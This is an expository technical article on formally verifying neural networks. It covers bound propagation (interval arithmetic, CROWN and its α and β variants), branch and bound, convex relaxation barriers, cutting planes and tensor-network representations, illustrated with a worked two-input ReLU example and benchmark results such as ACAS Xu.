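# Scaling formal verification to deep neural networks: bound propagation, tensor contraction and the limits of proof

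## Networks, properties, guarantees and tensors

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. It grew out of the verification of ordinary software, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct. The usual alternative is testing, in which engineers run the network on many inputs and check the outputs. Testing finds faults, but it cannot cover every input to a network that takes real numbers, because there are effectively infinitely many.

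Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in a contest, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, along with networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, power-grid control and malware detection. The largest network has 138 million parameters. The best tools compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. When the limits are too loose, the tools split the problem into cases. Another approach is to count the inputs that violate the property, for example by writing the network as a tensor network, a web of small arrays, and multiplying it out.

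### The network and the question

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. In the notation of Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the input x is z₀, and layer i computes

zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a vector of constants (the biases) and σᵢ is the activation function. The last layer's values are the output, y = f(x). Training sets the weights and biases, and verification treats them as fixed. Much of the literature deals with the activation function ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without activation functions, the layers would combine into a single linear formula, and finding its largest value over a box of inputs would be easy. Each ReLU, however, either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations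 of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

In layer notation, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W₂ is the single row (1, 1), and all biases are zero. The input (1, 0) gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y = 2. The input (0.5, −1) gives h₁ = −0.5 and h₂ = 1.5, so the first ReLU outputs zero and y = 1.5. The largest output on the square is 2.

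The claims that y ≤ 3 and that y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input are both true of this network, as its maximum shows. But a verifier starts with only the weights and the box, and a given method may not be able to prove either claim from these. The second claim is harder to prove.

Both claims are instances of a verification query, which has the general form

for all x in X: ψ(f(x)).

X is the set of allowed inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. Albarghouthi uses the older vocabulary of program verification, in which membership of X is the precondition and ψ the postcondition. The negation of the query is a search:

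find an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

Such an x is a counterexample. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists, so most tools search for one, and showing that the search must fail proves the property. The competition's input files also describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language of these files a formal grammar and meaning. After a line with the version number, the query whether y ≤ 2.5 looks like this in their syntax:

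```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The weights are absent because they are stored in a separate model file, the same one that runs in deployment. The label float64 specifies the number type because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. Roy and colleagues count this mismatch among the possible sources of wrong proofs.

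### Local robustness

The property we would most like to prove usually has no mathematical definition, so it cannot be proved. For example, nobody can define mathematically what makes an image show a cat, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why we train networks to recognise cats in the first place. Verification therefore checks partial properties that any good classifier or controller should have.

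The most studied of these is local robustness. Take a classifier with one score per class, and an input x₀ whose correct class is c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, and for all classes j ≠ c: f_c(x) > f_j(x).

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a picture, the condition allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to ε, so X is a box centred on x₀. A counterexample is an altered picture inside the box for which some other class scores at least as high as c.

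The property concerns one input at a time. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to the next photograph, so describing a whole classifier requires repeating the query over a test set and reporting the share of inputs that pass.

### A control property: ACAS Xu

The standard example of a property that covers a whole region of situations comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version used a two-gigabyte lookup table, which its developers replaced with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify these networks.

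Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

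One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down covers an intruder directly ahead and closing. Its input set X contains every situation that meets these conditions:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- its heading, relative to the aircraft's own, is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

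The condition ψ is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At those speeds the two aircraft close the gap in under a second, so an advisory to carry on would be plainly wrong. Reluplex, the verifier that the paper introduced, took 28,156 seconds (nearly eight hours) to prove the property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

Other properties failed. For one network with a large vertical separation, Reluplex found an input whose advisory differed from the one in the original lookup table, a real fault for which the remedy was retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample shows that the network violates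 the written property, but sometimes it is the property that should change. Albarghouthi reports that verification researchers commonly consider specification harder than verification, and agrees with them.

The same study tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five input points and five radii. At one point, Reluplex found counterexamples for radii of 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025. At another, it proved robustness at every radius, but the proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for radius 0.1. A larger box takes longer to verify because it leaves more ReLUs undecided.

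ACAS Xu has since become an easy benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools each solved all 186 queries on the 45 networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either reports the property as proved or returns a counterexample.

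Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Suppose the best upper bound a verifier can prove in the two-input example is y ≤ 4. If the query is y ≤ 3, the verifier should answer "unknown", because it hasn't ruled out values above 3 or shown that the network can produce one (in fact, y never exceeds 2). Many fast verifiers behave this way because, as Liu and colleagues explain, they replace the exact set of reachable outputs with a larger set that has a simpler shape. This keeps them sound but makes them incomplete.

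A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure behind Reluplex is sound and complete. But when they checked the first ACAS Xu property on 45 networks, Reluplex took more than four days in total to finish 41 of them and timed out on the other four. If a complete verifier times out before a user's deadline, the property remains undecided, just as it does when an incomplete verifier returns "unknown".

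A counterexample is also easier for others to check than the answer "proved". It is a list of numbers that anyone can feed through the network to see the result. Verifiers usually return "proved" without comparable evidence, so the answer is only reliable if the verifier is sound in practice as well as in theory.

### Kinds of guarantee

A proof that a property holds for all inputs is the strongest result, but it often takes too much computation. It is also the wrong goal for some properties, because a network may already be known to fail on a few inputs, and then it is more useful to find out how many. The methods in this field give four kinds of result.

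| Guarantee | Typical statement | What it excludes | What it does not exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | No x in X violates ψ | Every violation inside X | Violations outside X; harm that ψ fails to describe |
| Exact count or probability | Exactly 3 of the 9 inputs in X violate ψ | Any other number of violations in X | The violations it has counted; a different rate if some inputs occur more often than assumed |
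| Statistical certificate | With 95% confidence, at most 2 in a million inputs drawn from a distribution D violate ψ | A higher rate under D, apart from the 5% risk of an unlucky sample | Rare violations; an adversary who looks for them; a higher rate under another distribution |
| Estimate with no guarantee for the particular network | About 1 input in 10,000 violates ψ | Nothing with certainty | An error of any size on this network, even if the method is accurate on average over many networks |

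The figures in the third row correspond to the 1.5 million simulated encounters that, according to Katz and colleagues, were part of earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system. Suppose the system passed all of them, and they were independent draws from the encounters that aircraft really meet. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. With n at 1.5 million, that threshold is 2 in a million. A failure rate that low may be good enough for many purposes, but it is compatible with a fault that appears every time a particular rare geometry occurs.

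A count of zero violations over a finite set proves the property for every input in that set. Over a continuous set, a zero probability of violation is not quite a proof. In the two-input network, for example, the property y < 2 is false because y equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1. Yet those inputs form one edge of the square, and an edge has no area, so a uniformly random input violates the property with probability zero.

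### Tensors and contraction

Tensors provide a way to handle the very large tables of numbers needed for exact counts over large finite sets, without writing the tables out. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks* (2013) describes a single number as a tensor with no index, a vector as a tensor with one and a matrix as a tensor with two. An array of 2 × 2 × 2 numbers has three indices.

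Contraction is the basic operation on tensors. It pairs an index of one tensor with an index of another that has the same number of values, multiplies the matching entries, and sums over the shared index, leaving only the other indices. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example. Another example uses a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor made of two layers, the first with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the second with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Contracting the index that numbers the layers with the vector (2, 3) adds twice the first layer to three times the second, which gives the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 2).

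With three or more tensors there is a choice of what to contract first. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), let B have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and let v be the vector (1, 2). One can first multiply the matrices, which gives AB with rows (3, 1) and (1, 0), and then apply AB to v, which gives (5, 1). Or one can first compute Bv = (3, 1) and then apply A, which gives (5, 1) again. The result has to agree, because both routes evaluate the same sum,

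Σⱼ Σₖ Aᵢⱼ Bⱼₖ vₖ,

and the order in which one adds up a finite sum makes no difference.

The two routes do take different amounts of work. The number of multiplications needed to contract two tensors is the product of the sizes of all their indices, with the shared index counted once. The first route therefore needs 8 + 4 = 12 multiplications and the second 4 + 4 = 8. If each index has D values, the first needs D³ + D² and the second 2D². At D = 1,000, that is about a billion multiplications against two million. *Density-matrix renormalization group* (2023) gives a three-tensor example with a different shape, in which one order scales as D⁵ and the other as D⁴. Finding the order that needs the fewest multiplications is NP-complete in general, according to the lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026).

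A tensor network is a large tensor written as many small tensors joined by shared indices. Contracting all the shared indices would reproduce the large tensor, so nobody has to write it out. The number of values a shared index can take is its bond dimension, which largely determines how much memory the network needs and how much computation contraction takes. When the small tensors form a chain, each joined only to its neighbours, the network is a tensor train. Physicists call this a matrix product state, and *Neural and Tensor Networks in the Study of Quantum Annealing Processors* (2026) gives both names. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, single out tensor trains because they are easier to compute with than tensor networks of arbitrary shape.

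### A network's weights and a network's function

Deep learning software uses the word "tensor" for the plain arrays that hold a network's weights. In that sense every neural network already consists of tensors, and the first step of the two-input example, h = W₁x, is a contraction. But contracting all the weights does not give the function that the network computes, because it leaves out the ReLUs. In the example, contracting W₂ with W₁ gives the row (2, 0), that is, the formula y = 2x₁. This agrees with the network only where neither ReLU replaces a negative number with 0. At the input (−1, 0), the formula gives −2 and the network gives 0.

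Tabulating the function over a finite set of inputs also gives a tensor, and this one takes the ReLUs into account. For example, if x₁ and x₂ take only the values −1, 0 and 1, the outputs form a 3 × 3 table.

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The table is a tensor with one index per input, and it fully describes the network on these nine points. For example, it shows exactly three violations of the property y ≤ 1. It gives no information about the points in between. Katz and colleagues raise this objection to verification methods that replace a continuous region with a grid, because the conclusion is only as good as the assumption that the grid represents the region.

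This table is also a short tensor train. Let G have the rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let H have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their product GH is the table, and their shared index takes two values, so the bond dimension is 2. The train saves no space at this size, since G and H hold 12 numbers and the table holds 9. With twenty inputs of three values each, the full table has 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion, while a train with bond dimension 2 holds 228 numbers. But most tables of that size have no such train. An arbitrary table can need a bond dimension of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, in the middle of the chain, and then the train is no smaller than the table.

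Tabulation works for any function between finite sets. In *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026) use a version with an extra index for the output, called a basis encoding. An entry is 1 if the function maps that input to that output, and 0 otherwise. For the nine-point example, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 2, that makes 27 entries, nine of them equal to 1. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels per pixel, the table of outputs alone would have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. That tensor is well defined, but no computer could store it in full. Any exact calculation with it must use a network of much smaller tensors, if one exists that keeps the computation feasible.

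## Bounding a network's outputs and splitting into cases

The two-input network takes real numbers as inputs, so a table of outputs cannot prove the two claims about it, y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5. The leading verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer in turn, ending with the output. An upper limit of 2.5 or less on y proves both claims. If the limit is above 2.5, the verifier has to tighten it or split the input square into cases to prove both.

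### Interval bounds

The cheapest method gives every neuron two numbers, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A weighted sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight at its upper limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the rule for a linear layer as

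l_out = W⁺ l_in + W⁻ u_in + b,
u_out = W⁺ u_in + W⁻ l_in + b.

W⁺ is W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ is W with its positive entries set to zero. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the example, the weights of h₂ = x₁ − x₂ split into W⁺ = (1, 0) and W⁻ = (0, −1). The upper limit of h₂ is 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2, and its lower limit is −2. h₁ has the same limits. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and the sum gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, which proves neither claim.

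For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2, but h₁ equals 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h₂ only at (1, −1). The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce fill the diamond |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2, which has area 8. The two intervals describe a square of area 16 because they do not encode that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate the loss with these same two sums and no ReLUs. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. In a deep network the excess accumulates, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

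### Linear relaxation: CROWN

The remedy is to bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs and substitute numbers only at the end. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN, the standard method of this kind, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN first bounds every activation function above and below with straight lines.

Suppose that the input h of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns h, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Either way it is already linear. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and CROWN uses the relaxation

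αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's endpoints on the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the ReLU.

To find an upper limit on the output, CROWN then works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's values.
2. Replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line.
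3. Write the inputs of those ReLUs in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs remain, then take the largest value over the box.

The last step has a closed formula. The largest value of a·x + c on a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). The same procedure gives the limits l and u for the hidden neurons by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output.

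In the example both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 2(h + 2)/4 = h/2 + 1. The backward pass gives

y ≤ (h₁/2 + 1) + (h₂/2 + 1) = (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the first claim. In the third expression, h₁ and h₂ are still written as functions of the same inputs, so x₂ cancels and the bound is tighter than the one from intervals. The second claim, y ≤ 2.5, is still unproven.

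CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The radii they certified were up to 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope.

### Optimised slopes: α-CROWN

The input bounds l and u determine the upper line of an unstable ReLU, but the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This choice doesn't depend on the property being verified, and for some properties no combination of 0 and 1 slopes gives bounds tight enough to prove the property.

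Suppose the claim is that y is never smaller than x₁, which is true of the example network. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two ReLUs, the relaxation gives

y − x₁ ≥ (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −|α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|. All four combinations of slopes 0 and 1 give −1, which is too low to prove the claim. Setting both slopes to ½ gives 0, which proves it.

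The extension α-CROWN adjusts every slope to improve the limit, using gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search that trains networks. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound limit, so the verifier can stop the search at any point. Better slopes don't help with the claim y ≤ 2.5, because both ReLUs have positive weights in y and the upper limit therefore uses only the upper lines.

### Branch and bound

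Splitting an unstable ReLU into two cases, h < 0 and h ≥ 0, removes the need to relax it, since it is linear in each case. For the claim y ≤ 2.5, a split on h₁ gives the following:

- If h₁ < 0, the first ReLU returns 0. The second still needs its upper line, so y ≤ h₂/2 + 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- If h₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns h₁, and y ≤ h₁ + h₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. This is too loose, so the verifier splits again on h₂.
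  - If h₂ < 0, then y = h₁ ≤ 2.
  - If h₂ ≥ 0, then y = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The limit is 2 in all three final cases, so y ≤ 2 on the whole square. This proves the second claim and gives the exact maximum. Two ReLUs have four combinations of cases, but the verifier needed only three cases because one limit covered everything with h₁ < 0.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the general search as a tree. The root is the original query, and each node below it adds a decision about one ReLU. At every node, the verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out a violation, the verifier abandons that branch. If it finds an actual counterexample, the whole search ends. Otherwise, it splits again. The search is complete because once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU on a branch, the network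 is linear there and needs no relaxation.

Users often run many similar queries on one network, for instance to find the largest radius at which a classifier is robust. A combination of ReLU cases that cannot occur in a large box cannot occur in a smaller box inside it either, so Elsaleh and colleagues' method stores these combinations and skips them in later queries. In the verifier Marabou, the method completed three kinds of task up to 1.9 times as fast as solving each query from scratch.

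The order of the splits also affects the size of the tree. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. The first estimates how much each split would improve the limit. The second uses the same estimate to shortlist the most promising splits, then computes the actual limits for those before one is chosen. On the hardest of three image classifiers, the extra computation cut the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

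### Dual variables for the splits: β-CROWN

A split adds a constraint, such as h₁ ≥ 0, but CROWN's backward pass ignores it when taking the final maximum or minimum over the whole box. This did no harm in the calculation above, but it does in the next one.

Take the case in which h₁ and h₂ are both at least 0, so that y = 2x₁, and look for a lower limit on y. Over the whole square, 2x₁ goes down to −2. But at x₁ = −1 the sum h₁ + h₂ is −2, so that input does not belong to the case. To use this, choose two numbers β₁ and β₂ that are at least 0. Wherever h₁ and h₂ are at least 0, subtracting β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ can only lower the value, so

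y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With β₁ = β₂ = 0 this gives the old limit of −2. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 the right-hand side is zero everywhere, which proves y ≥ 0.

The numbers β₁ and β₂ are dual variables, or Lagrange multipliers. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds such a term for every split as the backward pass goes through each layer, and tunes the multipliers together with the slopes α. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound.

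The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. If the box were restricted to x₁ ≥ 0.1, h₁ and h₂ could not both be negative, because their sum 2x₁ would be at least 0.2. For negative splits the verifier adds β(h₁ + h₂) instead of subtracting it, and here that term is at least 0.2β. The lower limit therefore grows without bound as β grows, which shows that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with plain CROWN cannot detect such cases, so it is incomplete unless a slower solver checks them.

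Earlier tools handled splits exactly by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for every case. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with the best α and β gives the same bound as that linear program if both use the same bounds on the hidden neurons. β-CROWN may do better if it also tightens those hidden bounds in the same search. Above all, it runs on graphics processors, which handle many cases at once.

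The experiments used three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ran 100 robustness queries on each, with a limit of one hour per query. On the hardest classifier, a verifier that solves linear programs averaged 1,021 cases and 2,368 seconds per query, and ran out of time on 36% of queries. β-CROWN with the better splitting rule averaged 208,018 cases and 118 seconds, and ran out of time on 3%. On the deepest classifier, it averaged 41 cases and under six seconds, and finished every query.

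### Undecided queries

A verifier that uses only relaxation fails by answering "unknown". With branch and bound, failure usually takes the form of a timeout.

The times in the CIFAR-10 experiment are more uneven than the averages suggest. β-CROWN solved more than 90% of the queries within ten seconds. If the three timeouts on the hardest classifier count as an hour each, they account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. A query tends to finish quickly or not at all, so a run that has lasted an hour will seldom finish if given a few more minutes.

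To estimate how many true properties a verifier fails to prove, researchers also run an attack, which uses gradient steps to search for an altered image that changes the classification. If the attack succeeds, the image is not robust, so the share of images that survive the attack is an upper limit on the share that any verifier could prove robust. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, with changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, β-CROWN proved robustness for 46.5% of 200 images, and 65% survived the attack. That left 18.5% of the images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

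The difficulty depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs, since k of them can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. More ReLUs become unstable as the box grows. At the input (0.5, 0), the example network has h₁ = h₂ = 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, both values stay between 0.3 and 0.7, so both ReLUs are stable, y is exactly 2x₁, and the proof needs no relaxation or splitting. Once the radius exceeds 0.25, both ReLUs become unstable. The same effect made the proofs for larger radii so slow in the ACAS Xu study.

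### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

A tighter limit at the root of the tree can save many splits, so it matters how tight a relaxation can be. The tightest convex region around a single unstable ReLU is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and h. At the input (1, 0) of the example, both ReLUs return 1, but the triangles allow each of them to return 1.5, for a total of 3. Any method that relaxes the two ReLUs separately in this way has to allow that point, so it cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting, whichever lines it uses.

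Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this is a general barrier. They put CROWN and many related methods into one framework and proved that none of them can give tighter bounds than the best relaxation of this single-neuron type. This includes methods that start from the dual problem, which searches over multipliers instead of neuron values.

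To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible single-neuron relaxation by solving a linear program for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies as they are or after some change of at most ε per pixel. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, only a range for the robust error is known.

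| Training | ε | Robust error, from exact solver | Upper limit, best single-neuron relaxation | Upper limit, fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the ordinary network, the enormous computation lowered the limit from 35% to 26%, but the true figure is at most 13.5%. Better optimisation within the framework therefore removes less than half of the excess. Salman and colleagues say the excess arises partly because the limits l and u describe each neuron of a layer separately, which discards correlations between neurons, and partly because loose limits in early layers make later ones looser still. Methods that try to pass the barrier mostly address the first cause.

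### Cutting planes

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they relate its output to each of its inputs instead of to their weighted sum alone. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 imply

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

and for the other neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any split.

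A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, so the method adds them only as needed. It first solves a linear program that maximises the output over the triangles. Suppose the solution is the input (1, 1), with relaxed ReLU values of 2 and 1. The second value violates ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, since the right-hand side is 0 at this input, so the method adds that inequality and solves again. The maximum is still 3, but it is now at (1, −1), where the other inequality is violated. Adding that inequality lowers the maximum to 2. Inequalities that remove a false optimum but keep every true point are called cutting planes. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that identifies a neuron's most violated inequality in time proportional to its number of inputs.

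They tested the idea on the first 1,000 images for each of seven classifiers, leaving out the misclassified ones. On the largest fully connected network, the baseline DeepPoly, which uses the same lines as CROWN, proved 259 images robust at 5.6 seconds per image. A linear program over the triangles proved 307 at 2,825 seconds, and adding cutting planes raised that to 528 at 3,451 seconds. A fast version without a linear program, which gives each neuron at most one new upper line, proved 392 at 57 seconds. All of these were far below 911, the upper bound set by attacks. The fast version proved more images than the full linear program over the triangles on six of the seven networks, so adding one well-chosen inequality usually helped more than solving the weaker relaxation exactly.

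Leading tools have since adopted cutting planes. One such tool is an extension of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the extension derives cutting planes from logical implications in the search tree and uses them to tighten the bounds at the root.

### Joint relaxation of several neurons

The correlation between neurons of one layer can also enter the relaxation directly. In the example, ReLU(h) − h/2 equals |h|/2, which is at most 1 for each neuron. Two separate relaxations therefore allow the sum of these terms to reach 2. But consider the two neurons together in each combination of cases:

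- both inputs at least 0: the sum is h₁/2 + h₂/2 = x₁;
- only h₁ at least 0: it is h₁/2 − h₂/2 = x₂;
- only h₂ at least 0: it is −x₂;
- both negative: it is −x₁.

None of these exceeds 1 on the square. This gives the joint inequality ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 1, so y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. The separate lines gave y ≤ x₁ + 2.

Generating such inequalities for a whole network is expensive, because the number of possible groups is large and each group has many combinations of cases. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore do it for only a few neurons. Their method runs in four steps:

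1. It computes ordinary single-neuron limits with DeepPoly.
2. It scores the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from those that choose splits, and selects two or three from one layer.
3. It computes a limit for each joint inequality in every combination of the neurons' cases, and keeps the loosest limit so that the inequality holds in all of them.
4. It uses the new inequalities to tighten the limits of all neurons by linear programming.

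Two neurons give 4 joint inequalities for each choice of slopes, three give 20 and four give 72, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three neurons.

They built the method into Marabou and ran 344 local robustness queries on digit classifiers, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query. The three versions of the verifier differed only in how they computed the initial bounds. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with partial joint relaxation. It solved only 94 with joint relaxation of nearly all neurons, because computing the inequalities took so much of the time. The contrast was greatest on a network of 8 × 100 neurons with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of returning zero. On that network's 100 queries, the three versions solved 33, 98 and 0, respectively.

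The reverse happened on a network with multiplication and softmax layers, where the full joint relaxation solved all 36 queries, the partial one solved 29 and DeepPoly solved 10. The best amount of joint relaxation thus depends on the network. Easy queries often ran faster with DeepPoly alone, because they didn't need the extra inequalities.

Splitting can compensate very effectively for a weak relaxation, as Wang and colleagues showed in 2021. They stopped β-CROWN early and compared it with kPoly and PRIMA, two methods that relax groups of neurons jointly, and with the cutting planes of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues. The figures are the percentages of 1,000 images that each method proved robust.

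| Classifier | CROWN | kPoly | Cutting planes | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Attack ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 neurons | 16.0 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |

On the small convolutional digit classifier, β-CROWN took 7 seconds per image and came within half a percentage point of the ceiling, while PRIMA took 42 seconds. The comparison in the first row is less direct because Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the allotted time there on an exact solver that tightened some of the hidden limits before any splitting began. A tighter relaxation is worth using only if it removes more cases than the verifier could have worked through in the same time.

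### Polynomial bounds stored as tensors

Curved bounds can follow a ReLU more closely than straight lines. On the interval from −2 to 2, the parabola (h + 2)²/8 lies above the ReLU and touches it at both ends. Using it for both neurons in the example gives

y ≤ (h₁ + 2)²/8 + (h₂ + 2)²/8 = x₁ + 1 + (x₁² + x₂²)/4 ≤ 2.5.

This is just enough to prove the second claim without a split.

The parabola is a Bernstein polynomial, whose smallest and largest coefficients bound its values over the box. The difficulty is that a polynomial in n inputs, with degree up to d in each, has (d + 1)ⁿ coefficients, which form a tensor with one index per input. An earlier tool, BERN-NN, stored that tensor in full. *BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) instead stores each term of the polynomial as n rows of d + 1 numbers, one row per input. Multiplying one number from each row of a term, then adding these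 products over all terms, gives any entry of the full tensor. With ten inputs and degree 4, the full tensor has about 9.8 million entries, while a polynomial with 100 terms needs only 5,000 numbers in the new format.

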